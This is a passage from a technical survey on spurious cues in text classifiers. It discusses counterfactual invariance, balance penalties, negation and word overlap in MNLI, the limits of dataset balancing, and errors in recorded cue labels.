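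The 2019 example with the reversed name is about classification and applies unchanged, as does the theorem about joint error. The bound based on supports doesn't apply to the main example, because it assumes covariate shift. All four combinations of name and wording occur in both the training and the test reviews, so there is no lack of support, and a representation that keeps both features loses no information. A classifier that follows the name has a weighted training error of 23% but a test error of 90%, because the labels that go with each combination have changed. An analyst who checks only whether the test reviews resemble training reviews would miss this change.

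Representation-induced confounding bias is an error in an estimated effect, so a classifier can't literally have it. The closest counterpart to age is the wording, which is correlated with both the name and the label. If a penalty removes the wording, accuracy falls. The method for limiting the bias doesn't carry over either, because when the text reveals the cue, the odds of the cue given the full text are zero or infinite, which makes Γ infinite for any representation that leaves the cue uncertain.

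The 2026 argument about stretching and squeezing applies to predicted outcomes as well as effects, so a similar conflict should occur in a text classifier with a marginal penalty. In the film reviews, the prediction loss separates praising from critical reviews, while the penalty pulls them together because one kind usually names the director. A conditional penalty avoids that conflict but still conflicts with the prediction loss over the use of the name, which is desirable. Melnychuk and colleagues experimented on tabular records and digit images and compared whole treatment groups, so they tested neither text nor the conditional penalty.

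## Misjudged cues and causal directions

A classifier can ignore the director's name, because it has no bearing on whether a film review is positive. Negation in MNLI is harder to handle. The word "not" predicts contradiction too strongly in that dataset, but it also changes what a sentence means, so a classifier that ignored it would mislabel many pairs.

### Cues that carry meaning

In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He call a feature irrelevant if changing it hardly ever changes the correct label, as with "Spielberg" in a review. They call it necessary but not sufficient if changing it often changes the label, but its presence alone doesn't determine it. For example, the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time", but a reader can't tell how the two are related if "not"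 is blanked out. The word isn't sufficient, because many hypotheses that contain "not" don't contradict their premises.

Word overlap, the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise, works the same way. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but if "teacher" replaces "actor" in the hypothesis, it no longer follows. However, a hypothesis can contain all the premise's words and still not follow from it.

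Joshi and colleagues tested the effect of removing such a feature, word overlap, from RoBERTa's representations. Their method repeatedly finds a direction from which a linear classifier can predict the feature, then deletes that direction. After about 300 rounds, it had largely removed overlap, and accuracy had dropped sharply on the hardest group, pairs with high overlap and no entailment. For comparison, they added "!!" to some hypotheses as an irrelevant cue, and removing that cue barely affected accuracy.

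Balancing the training data didn't make the classifier's accuracy independent of overlap either. The researchers trained it on high-overlap pairs, with all labels equally common, and tested it on low-overlap pairs. Accuracy was poor, especially on entailments, even though overlap didn't predict the label in training. A likely reason is that the two groups require different knowledge. For example, a high-overlap pair may require knowing that "the whole week" means "the entire week", and a low-overlap pair may require knowing that northern Canada is cold.

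In the MNLI experiment by Veitch and colleagues, a conditional penalty on negation improved worst-group accuracy, apparently in conflict with these results. But their penalty discourages overuse of "not" without prohibiting its use. It acts on predictions, and a perfect classifier can use the word and still satisfy conditional balance, because it predicts "contradiction" for every contradiction, with or without a negation word. A penalty on the representation also allows the classifier to use the word, provided the network has computed the label before the layer where the penalty applies, but deleting the feature afterwards does not.

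Counterfactual invariance is the wrong goal for negation, since deleting "not" *should* change the prediction. Joshi and colleagues make this objection and argue that features like negation are more common in language tasks than irrelevant ones. The gain on MNLI is still useful, but it doesn't show that the classifier became invariant.

### Balance without invariance

Passing a balance test doesn't show that a classifier is invariant, even when invariance is the right goal. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives an extreme case in which the prediction depends on whether the cue matches a hidden coin toss. Suppose half of all film reviews open with a question, regardless of anything else about them, and a classifier calls a review positive if it either names the director or opens with a question, but not both. Whatever the label, half of its predictions are positive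 among reviews that name the director and half among those that don't. Both kinds of balance are therefore perfect, even though adding or removing the director's name changes every prediction.

That classifier is useless because its accuracy is 50%, and a balanced classifier that is accurate can't depend on the cue as much. Fawkes and Evans derive a formula for the case where the cue and the prediction are both binary. If a share p of the predictions is negative in both groups, the share that changes when the cue is switched can be anywhere from zero to twice the smaller of p and 1 − p. In the film reviews, a conditionally balanced classifier that is right on 80% of each label could therefore change its answer on up to 40% of reviews. For example, it might misjudge the shortest fifth of the reviews when they name the director and the longest fifth when they don't.

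Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this gap and give two reasons for it. First, invariance is a condition on each text, whereas balance compares distributions, where changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Second, the data may not reveal the cue's influence, either because some values of the cue never occur in training or because an unrecorded common cause affects both the cue and the rest of the text.

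For example, suppose a classifier adds 1 to a review's score if it names the director and subtracts 2 if it has the dry style of a certain newspaper. If 80% of the reviews that name the director come from that newspaper, compared with 30% of the others, the newspaper's style lowers the first group's average by 1 more than the second's. This cancels the effect of the name, so the groups have equal average scores, and a wide-kernel MMD, which mostly compares averages, is almost zero. But deleting the name still lowers the score of every review that contains it, and the groups' averages will differ if the newspaper's share of either group changes.

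Fawkes and Evans go further and prove that independence conditions alone put no limit on how often predictions change. Among discrete causal models that satisfy these conditions, the invariant ones are so rare that a random draw would practically never produce one. But training doesn't draw models at random. Using the director's name as evidence can improve a network's predictions, and the penalty removes that benefit, while combining the name with a review's length offers little benefit in the first place. In the experiments by Veitch and colleagues, the penalty that matched the causal structure reduced sensitivity to edits.

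They also show that, for almost all discrete models, an invariant function can use only variables that the cue doesn't affect. This is troubling for cues such as a writer's gender, which can influence nearly every word. If the cue affects every variable, the only invariant classifier gives every text the same label. An analyst may then have to settle for predictions that change only rarely or slightly when the cue does.

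### Unknown and mixed causal directions

Choosing a penalty also requires knowing whether the label shaped the text, which can't be told from the task's name alone. Lyu and Jin (2023), in *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts*, describe three ways a sentiment label can arise. A reviewer may choose a rating and then justify it, in which case the causal direction is from label to text. A reviewer may instead describe the experience, weigh it up and then choose a rating, or an annotator may read the review and guess the rating. In both of these cases, the direction is from text to label. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, likewise notes that one can often describe the same task in either direction.

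One data set can contain both causal directions. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, tried to sort reviews by direction using the *peak-end rule*, a finding that people judge an experience in hindsight mainly by its most intense moment and its end. They scored the sentiment of each sentence and compared the star rating with two averages. If the rating was closer to the average of all sentences, they assumed the reviewer had weighed everything up before rating. If it was closer to the average of the strongest and last sentences, they assumed the rating had come first.

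This method classified the text as coming first in 56% of Yelp reviews, 54% of Amazon reviews and 39% of app reviews. These figures are weak evidence of a mixture. The method assigns every review to one side, so errors in the sentence scores could produce a fairly equal split even if all reviewers worked the same way. In one four-star restaurant review, the last sentence advises diners to ask for two dipping sauces "because one just won't do". This compliment scored only 1.6 out of 5, which put the peak-end average much further from the rating than it should have been. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can ask the reviewers.

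If a data set mixes the two causal directions, there may be no penalty that is correct for all of it. A core signal that satisfies conditional balance in one part and marginal balance in the other will generally satisfy neither across the whole data set.

### Matching the method to the structure

Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, ask which method suits which structure when the cue is unrecorded but the training data come from several sources, such as different hospitals or websites. They assume that the causal relationships are the same everywhere and that only the confounding between cue and label varies. Under their definition of such shifts, there are just three possible families of causal structure:

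| Structure | Example | What should match across sources | Guarantee for a new source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shapes the input | Eye disease and photos of the retina | The representation, among examples with the same label | Loss changes only through the label shares |
| Input shapes the label, with a confounder | Reviews and helpfulness votes | The representation, over all examples | None without further assumptions |
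| Input contains causes and effects of the label | Disease and a large set of medical tests | The probability of the label given the representation | The same predictor is best everywhere |

The first two conditions resemble conditional and marginal balance, but compare sources rather than groups with and without the cue. Wang and Veitch warn that enforcing the wrong condition can increase dependence on the cue, as the marginal penalty did in one of the Amazon experiments.

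Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced with the coloured digits, searches for a representation on which the same final classifier is the best choice in every source. This requirement is a looser version of the third condition. If the label shapes the text, the method works only when the sources have the same label shares, because the chance that a praising review is positive also depends on how common positive reviews are. Reweighting the sources so that their label shares match solves this problem.

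Wang and Veitch regard this reweighting as a change in the assumed causal structure, not just a training trick, and say that researchers often do it without mentioning it. They show that the method fails on a simplified version of the coloured digits when label shares differ between sources.

With augmentation, by contrast, the network would learn the best invariant predictor under any of the three causal structures if one could generate every version of a text that differs only in the cue and force the network to represent them all alike. In practice, nobody can generate every version, especially when the cue is unrecorded.

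### When the core signal goes with the cue

Knowing the causal direction may still not be enough. Veitch and colleagues assume that the part of the text unaffected by the cue is also statistically unrelated to it, apart from any association that their causal graphs allow. They name this assumption as their main limitation. If a common cause links the cue and that part of the text, their method discards useful information.

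For example, a classifier might be trained to detect substance abuse in notes from a specialist clinic and a general hospital, with mentions of withdrawal symptoms as the core signal. The clinic attracts severe cases, so 90% of its notes on patients with the condition mention withdrawal, compared with 50% at the hospital. Conditional balance therefore fails, even though the site didn't cause the symptoms. A classifier whose only input is this signal can achieve balance only by ignoring it.

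One remedy is to compare examples that share the common cause. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show that when the core signal varies between sources, the valid conditions for the other cues are those that hold within each source. In the example, an analyst who records severity could compare equally severe cases at the two sites. If nobody recorded it, the penalty can't distinguish differences between patients from differences in how the sites write notes.

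### Missing, mistaken and multiple cue labels

Makar and colleagues consider cue labels typically available in training, which is plausible for hospital sites but less so for the gender of a Twitter user. In their 2017 paper, Landeiro and Culotta predict the missing cue with a separate classifier and use the predictions in back-door adjustment. They first measured the effect of wrong labels by corrupting known gender labels. The standard deviation of the F1 score across different shifts rose from 0.028 with correct labels to 0.062 with 20% of them wrong, so the classifier was again much more sensitive to a shift.

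The trouble is that errors make the link between cue and label look weaker than it is. Landeiro and Culotta estimate the true correlation as

observed correlation × √(1 + variance of the errors / variance of the cue).

They then change predicted genders, aiming to start with those most likely to be wrong, until the observed correlation matches the estimate. With a gender classifier that had an F1 score of 0.78, this raised the F1 score for location by 10 to 15 points under the strongest shifts. Discarding uncertain predictions helped much less. But the correction needs a reasonably good cue classifier. When the gender classifier's F1 score fell to 0.56, the corrected method was less stable than using the predicted genders unchanged, with a standard deviation of 0.124 compared with 0.072.

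Errors in the recorded cue weaken a balance penalty too. Suppose the record of whether a film review names the director is wrong at random in 20% of cases, and a classifier predicts only from whether the name appears. Among positive reviews, 97% of those recorded as naming him do so, but so do 69% of those recorded as not naming him. The classifier's predictions therefore appear to differ by 28 percentage points between the groups instead of 100, and the conditional MMD² shrinks to about 8% of its correct value. Perfect balance on the flawed record would still mean perfect balance on the true one, but λ would have to be much larger to have the same effect.

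Errors in the recorded cue are worse when they depend on the text. If a cue classifier misses every review that refers to the director only by his films, those reviews end up in the wrong group, and even perfect balance on the recorded cue doesn't establish balance on the true cue.

Another approach infers the groups instead of the cue. *ZIN* (2022) uses extra information recorded with each example to divide the data into groups, choosing the division that makes unstable features stand out most, and then trains for invariance across the groups. This finds the invariant features only if the extra information meets certain conditions, so the method replaces one assumption about the data with another.

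When several cues are present, each may need a different penalty. Kaur and colleagues prove that no single independence condition is valid for every kind of relationship between cue and label. They tested this on digit images whose colour was linked to the label and whose rotation varied independently of it. When both shifted, ordinary training reached 25% accuracy, a marginal penalty 24% and a conditional penalty 32%. An adaptive method that chose the condition for each attribute reached 54%. This comparison may overstate the benefit of choosing the right condition, because the standard penalties compared sources, while the adaptive method also used the recorded attributes. The test is also weak evidence about text classifiers because it used images.

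When several cues are balanced jointly, the rarest combinations of label and cues soon have too few examples. In a set of 1,000 film reviews, with one cue as strong as the director's name, each rare combination has about 50 reviews. If two such cues are independent given the label, the rarest combinations have five reviews each, and with three cues they average half a review. Balancing each cue separately needs fewer examples, but a classifier can still exploit the cues in combination.

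### How far balancing a data set can go

Trying to remove shortcuts from the data instead of the model raises the same difficulty. In *Competency Problems* (2021), Gardner and colleagues argued that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious in language understanding, because context can always change what the word implies. In a data set that met their standard, no word would predict the label on its own.

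Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing either leaves misleading cues in the data or removes everything a model could learn from. Consider a training set of four texts: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once with each label, so the set is balanced. But a model can memorise the word pairs without learning what "not" does, then classify "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs too would require each of the four texts to appear equally often with both labels, which would leave nothing to learn. The same happens in any data set when all word combinations are balanced up to the length of the longest text.

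They also argue against removing every correlation. Readers constantly rely on defaults, such as the assumption that people are happy to receive a gift, and a model needs such defaults when a text doesn't spell everything out. They make an exception for social biases, which they want models to unlearn.

The argument is strong against removing *all* correlations but much weaker against balancing one cue that the analyst has good reason to distrust. Reweighting balanced such a cue in the film reviews without harming the core signal. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can reduce some spurious correlations and improve generalisation. In practice, though, balancing one cue can still strengthen another. If most of the negative reviews that name the director come from one magazine, giving them a weight of 5 turns that magazine's habits into a cue for a negative verdict.

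Eisenstein replies differently to Gardner and colleagues, comparing their standard with counterfactual invariance in a small artificial grammar. Its sentences combine a food, a verb that may be negated and an adjective, as in "the pizza isn't delicious". If 90% of the sentences about pizza are positive and 90% of those about sushi are negative, the food predicts the sentiment, but swapping the foods never changes the label. If half of the sentences in each class contain a negation, neither "isn't" nor "delicious" predicts the label on its own, but deleting the negation reverses it. Whether a word predicts the label on its own therefore does not establish whether changing that word would change the label.

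Natural text rarely has such an even balance of negation. If only 10% of the sentences in each class contain a negation, "delicious" predicts a positive label 90% of the time, and nobody would call that a bias in the data. Nearly every word will be informative to some degree, so Eisenstein concludes that identifying the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task. He suggests concentrating on words that predict the label even though changing them shouldn't affect it. This excludes negation, and Joshi and colleagues think neither standard is appropriate for it.

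Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather add training texts with negation and sarcasm, let models decline to answer, and use a few examples instead of large training sets. To show why models should be able to decline, they gave a RoBERTa sentiment classifier a sentence saying that, to the writer's great surprise, a film was different from what the writer had expected. The classifier was 99.99% confident that the sentence was positive. Using fewer training examples removes some opportunities to learn a cue, but not those in the text used to pretrain the language model.

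### Checks for each failure

Researchers can test whether a cue carries meaning by replacing it in 100 texts with other words that fit and asking people to label the edited texts without seeing the originals. Joshi and colleagues suggest using a language model to make the replacements, but the check is still expensive because people have to read the edited texts. If no label changes, replacing the cue probably changes the label in less than 3% of such texts, though the sample may lack the constructions in which the cue matters. For star ratings, the check measures what a reader would infer from the edited review, not how the reviewer felt.

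If a cue is irrelevant, switching it in held-out texts and counting how many predictions change tests invariance more directly than a balance penalty does. One should also look at accuracy alongside this count, which covers only the edits someone thought of.

Predictions should often change when a necessary cue such as overlap changes, so testing for reliance on the cue requires texts that share it but have different labels. In the HANS test set, all the pairs have complete overlap but only some are entailments. RoBERTa recognised 56% of the non-entailments in HANS, but 94% of those with high overlap in MNLI. HANS contains passives and adverbs that are rare in MNLI, so a low score may reflect unfamiliar grammar and not just reliance on overlap.

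The choice of penalty is harder to check. The first step is to ask how the labels were produced. People can also code the core signal in a sample of texts, with the cue hidden where possible, to see which kind of balance it satisfies. In the film reviews, the wording satisfies only conditional balance, which supports the conditional penalty. If neither kind of balance holds, the core signal is probably associated with the cue. This check can't establish the causal direction, because selection can produce conditional balance in text-to-label data too. Kaur and colleagues conclude that observed data can't in general identify the type of relationship, so someone has to specify it.

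Errors in the recorded cue values are easier to find. One can annotate the cue by hand in a few hundred texts, sampling rare combinations of label and cue more heavily, and calculate the error rate for each combination. This check covers only cues that someone has thought of. Testing on texts from a later period or another source can expose unknown cues, but the cause of a drop in accuracy remains unclear, and steady accuracy is evidence of robustness only for that period or source.

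After balancing a data set, one can recalculate how strongly the label is associated with every other recorded property, and train a simple classifier on word pairs or on part of the input. If the classifier beats guessing, a shortcut may remain, but the main model won't necessarily use it. Even if the classifier does no better than guessing, a larger model may find a pattern it missed.
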